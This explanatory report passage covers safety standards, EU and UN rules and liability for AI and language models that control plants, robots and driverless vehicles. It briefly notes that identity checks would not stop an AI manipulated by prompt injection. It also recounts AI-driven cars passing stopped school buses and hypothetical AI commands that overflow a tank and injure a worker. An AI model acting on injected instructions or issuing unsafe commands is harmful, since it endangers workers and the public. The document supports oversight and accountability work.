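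The NSA's announcement (2025) summarizes part of the advice as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance is not binding, gives no figures for acceptable delay, and does not list the commands that need a person. International AI standards are mostly about ordinary IT, according to the guidance, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

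No US federal rule seems to set specific conditions for an AI that controls a plant, but the general rules still apply, including those on lockout and management of change.

### Failure rates and integrity levels

A standard can become binding in several ways. In the EU, if a machine meets an officially listed standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The US process safety rule requires plants to document that their equipment follows generally accepted good engineering practice, and OSHA has recognized the US version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice. A buyer can also require compliance with a standard in a purchase contract.

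IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly, for example by closing a second valve when a tank is too full. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs), which set target failure rates.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for rarely used protections | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
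|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose the V-101 tank would overflow once every 5 years without a safety system, and the company accepts one overflow every 2,000 years. The safety system may fail at most once in every 400 times it is needed, which requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

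By the rule of thumb used earlier, about 1,200 tests without an error would show with 95% confidence that a language model fails less than 1 time in 400, and running that many is feasible in a simulator. Showing that a function in continuous use meets SIL 2 would take 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years. A thousand copies running in parallel could accumulate those hours in four months, but the testing would have to start again for a new version of the model.

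Even a perfect test record wouldn't be enough to meet the standards. The target rates are mainly about hardware, which fails at random as parts wear out. Software faults are design errors, which the standards try to prevent with a strict development process. Engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that fulfills it, and review and test that code. A language model has billions of numbers set by training, and no engineer can point to the ones that keep V-202 shut while V-201 is open. The model may also answer differently when someone rewords the request. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers AI, but it recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

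The practical solution is to leave the language model in the ordinary controls and build the safety system without it. IEC 61511 allows for failures in ordinary controls. Unless those controls meet the standard themselves, engineers must assume that they fail dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

Adding an AI to the ordinary controls can still invalidate the safety calculation. If the AI makes the liquid in the tank reach a dangerous level once a year instead of once every 5 years, the same safety system will let the tank overflow once in 400 years instead of once in 2,000. The safety system then no longer meets the company's target, even though it hasn't changed.

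ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the two main international standards bodies, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards can handle the first, additional methods can make up for the shortcomings of the second, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A small model that classifies one sensor's signal might fit the second class, while a language model in charge of an emergency shutdown would most likely belong to the third. The report contains no requirements. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add them, but it was still a draft in 2025. Even after publication, it will not be binding unless a law or contract refers to it.

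### Robots and industrial networks

The robot safety standard ISO 10218 has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the integrators who install robots. Before a robot may work near people, the integrator must assess the risks of the whole application, because the same arm is more dangerous holding a knife than a sponge. The robot also needs safety functions, such as a speed limit and a protective stop, that are reliable enough for the risk. The 2025 revision states those requirements more explicitly and adds cybersecurity requirements.

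A robot's safety functions have to work whatever software chooses its movements, so a language model can plan a path without being certified. Risk assessment is harder if the model is also free to choose new tasks. An integrator can assess a robot that packs sponges, but with a new task the robot may pick up an object that nobody assessed.

IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial cybersecurity, has separate requirements for plant owners, for integrators and other service providers, and for product suppliers. It divides a plant's network into zones and controls the connections between them. Its four security levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against well-funded attackers. Above the lowest level, software must prove its identity as people do, which fits the agencies' advice to give the AI its own identity. These identity checks would not stop an AI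 manipulated by prompt injection, because it would still log in with valid credentials.

### European rules for machines and infrastructure

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers machines such as packing lines, excavators and warehouse trucks. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed those duties and changed how the AI Act treats machinery.

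| Rules | Whom they bind | What they require first | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine | A risk assessment and proof of conformity, with an outside assessment for some AI safety functions | From January 20, 2027 |
| AI Act: infrastructure | Providers and users of AI safety components in road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Risk management, testing, logs and human oversight | From December 2, 2027 |
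| AI Act: products such as lifts and pressure equipment | Mainly providers of high-risk AI in those products | The same, as part of the product's usual assessment | From August 2, 2028 |
| Future AI requirements for machinery | Machine manufacturers | The European Commission still has to write them | By August 2, 2028 |

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. For example, a truck that moves pallets in hall A must be unable to drive itself into hall B. This requirement resembles the excavator's mission contract, but it applies to the machine's design and doesn't oblige anyone to approve individual movements.

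The regulation also allows the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while she can see where it is working. The machine must not run unless the supervisory function is active. The regulation excludes road vehicles, including driverless cars. Machines that were already on the market under the old directive don't have to meet the new requirements.

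Six categories of machinery must undergo an outside assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary. Two of them concern safety functions that use machine learning and have self-evolving behavior. For example, a trained model that uses a warehouse truck's camera to detect people and apply the brakes performs a safety function, so an outside body must assess it if it counts as self-evolving. If a language model only chooses the truck's route and an ordinary laser scanner stops the truck, the AI performs no safety function. The manufacturer can then usually assess the truck itself, which gives designers a reason to keep AI out of the safety functions.

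### The meaning of "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving." A model that keeps learning in the warehouse surely qualifies, but most models stop learning before installation, and it is unclear whether they qualify. *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, by the testing company Intertek, argues that a model with fixed parameters may still qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. A broad reading suits Intertek's business because it sells assessments, but a narrow one would exempt most of the trained models that now detect people.

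The Commission is writing a guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that an expert group endorsed the cybersecurity chapter on November 5, 2026, but that the editors had not yet agreed on the chapter on AI safety functions. Ten weeks before the regulation was due to apply, manufacturers still didn't know which of their products would need an outside assessment. The guide won't be legally binding, so a court could interpret the regulation's terms differently.

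Four industry associations had asked for a delay of at least 24 months because of this uncertainty. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay and argued that outside assessment was crucial for machines whose safety depends on AI. In early 2026, the associations dropped the request about AI without giving a reason, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

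### How the 2026 amendment treats machinery

The AI Act's high-risk duties were going to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, but a July 2026 amendment removed most of those duties. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers will benefit because, in principle, they won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

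Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticizes the change for leaving workers in a "two-year limbo." It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake, with no record that would let the driver find out why.

The gap is smaller than this suggests. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for other products to August 2028, so the wait for machinery is no longer than the wait for lifts. From January 2027, the European Union's machinery rules will also require manufacturers of self-evolving machines to make it possible to record their software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. But the critics are right about the driver, who gets no right to see these records. The rule provides for them only so that manufacturers can prove compliance when an authority asks.

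It is also uncertain which AI systems count as safety components. The European Union's amendment excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or optimizing performance, as long as safety isn't involved, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose an AI adjusts pumps at a waterworks to save electricity, and a bad command might burst a main. The amendment leaves unclear whether the AI's failure would still count as endangering anyone if a separate pressure trip would prevent the burst. The answer decides whether the duties of December 2027 apply.

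### Approving driverless cars before or after they drive

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules set common safety requirements and a shared way to validate the vehicles. The first of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In countries that apply the regulation, an authority has to approve the automated driving system before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulations adopted in June normally enter into force the following January.

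The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. The evidence for the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer has to keep monitoring the vehicles after it deploys them.

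The second text, a global technical regulation, is for countries such as the US where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It takes effect in each country only through that country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), written before the vote.

In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts after vehicles are on the road. Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met every applicable federal safety standard, and began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) examines how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply to the car. The federal standards were made for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, so even full compliance is little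 evidence of how well the software drives.

If a safety defect appears later, the manufacturer has to recall the vehicles, even when the repair is only a software update. In its school bus recall, Waymo made the repair quickly, but only after its cars had passed stopped buses. Cities and school districts have little power over these vehicles, although states can withdraw permits, as California did with Cruise. China used its permitting power on a larger scale when it suspended new permits after the Wuhan stoppage.

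Prior approval might not have caught the school bus defect either, because it arrived in a software update after the cars were in service. The UN rules would have helped only if Waymo's own procedures had included a test with a stopped bus, or if its monitoring had detected the violations early. A safety case is also limited to the situations its writers thought of. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than proof that the technology works. The best system would probably combine prior approval with the American power to investigate and order a recall afterward.

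### Who answers for a harmful command

Suppose an AI opens valve V-101 too far, and the tank overflows and injures a worker. The plant's owner bought the control software from an integrator, which built it on a language model from a third company. Responsibility would depend heavily on what went wrong.

| Cause of the overflow | Who would probably answer first | What a court would want to know |
|---|---|---|
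| The owner widened the AI's limits without a review | The plant's owner | Whether it followed its procedure for changes |
| The integrator's release check mixed up two units | The integrator | How it tested the check |
| The supplier replaced the model, and the new one broke a limit | The integrator, then perhaps the supplier | What the contract required before an update |

An employer remains responsible for protecting its workers even if a supplier made the mistake, so the owner can't pass on all of its duties. The CISA guidance advises owners to agree on everyone's role beforehand and to have suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give bad advice or act wrongly. It also recommends that the contract let the owner switch off AI features.

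In the EU, a company that changes a machine can become its legal manufacturer. This happens if the original manufacturer didn't plan the change and it creates or increases a risk that requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety controls. A factory that connects a language model to its packing machine could therefore have to prove that the machine meets the whole Machinery Regulation. If the added risk doesn't require such measures, the factory doesn't have this duty, even though the machine is more dangerous.

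The AI Act deals with the model supplier more directly. A company that sells a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with its model's supplier covering the information and technical access the company needs to comply. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its documentation and known failures. The European Union's amendment lets the provider avoid this duty to share by clearly stating that nobody may convert its system to high-risk use, which gives model suppliers a reason to put such a statement in their terms.

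Neither duty applies to AI in machinery, because the amendment took machinery out of that part of the act. The Commission must carry over the provisions on risk management, logs and incident reports, among others, but not the article on suppliers. Unless the Commission adds something similar, an integrator that builds a language model into a packing machine will have to negotiate for most of this information. The AI Act separately requires makers of general-purpose models to give basic documentation to companies that build on them.

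Compensation follows different rules, including a new EU directive on product liability that treats software, such as AI, as a product. It is due to cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The injured worker would have to prove that a defective product caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive doesn't cover the plant owner's losses, such as the damaged tank, and compensation for those depends on the owner's contracts.

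In the US, workers' compensation usually prevents an injured employee from suing the employer, so the employee would sue the integrator or the model supplier instead. State courts disagree on when software counts as a product, and there seems to be no leading case on a language model that moved industrial equipment.

The supervisor who approved the command is also in an uncertain position, because she may be the only person named in the log even if she had no way to catch the error.
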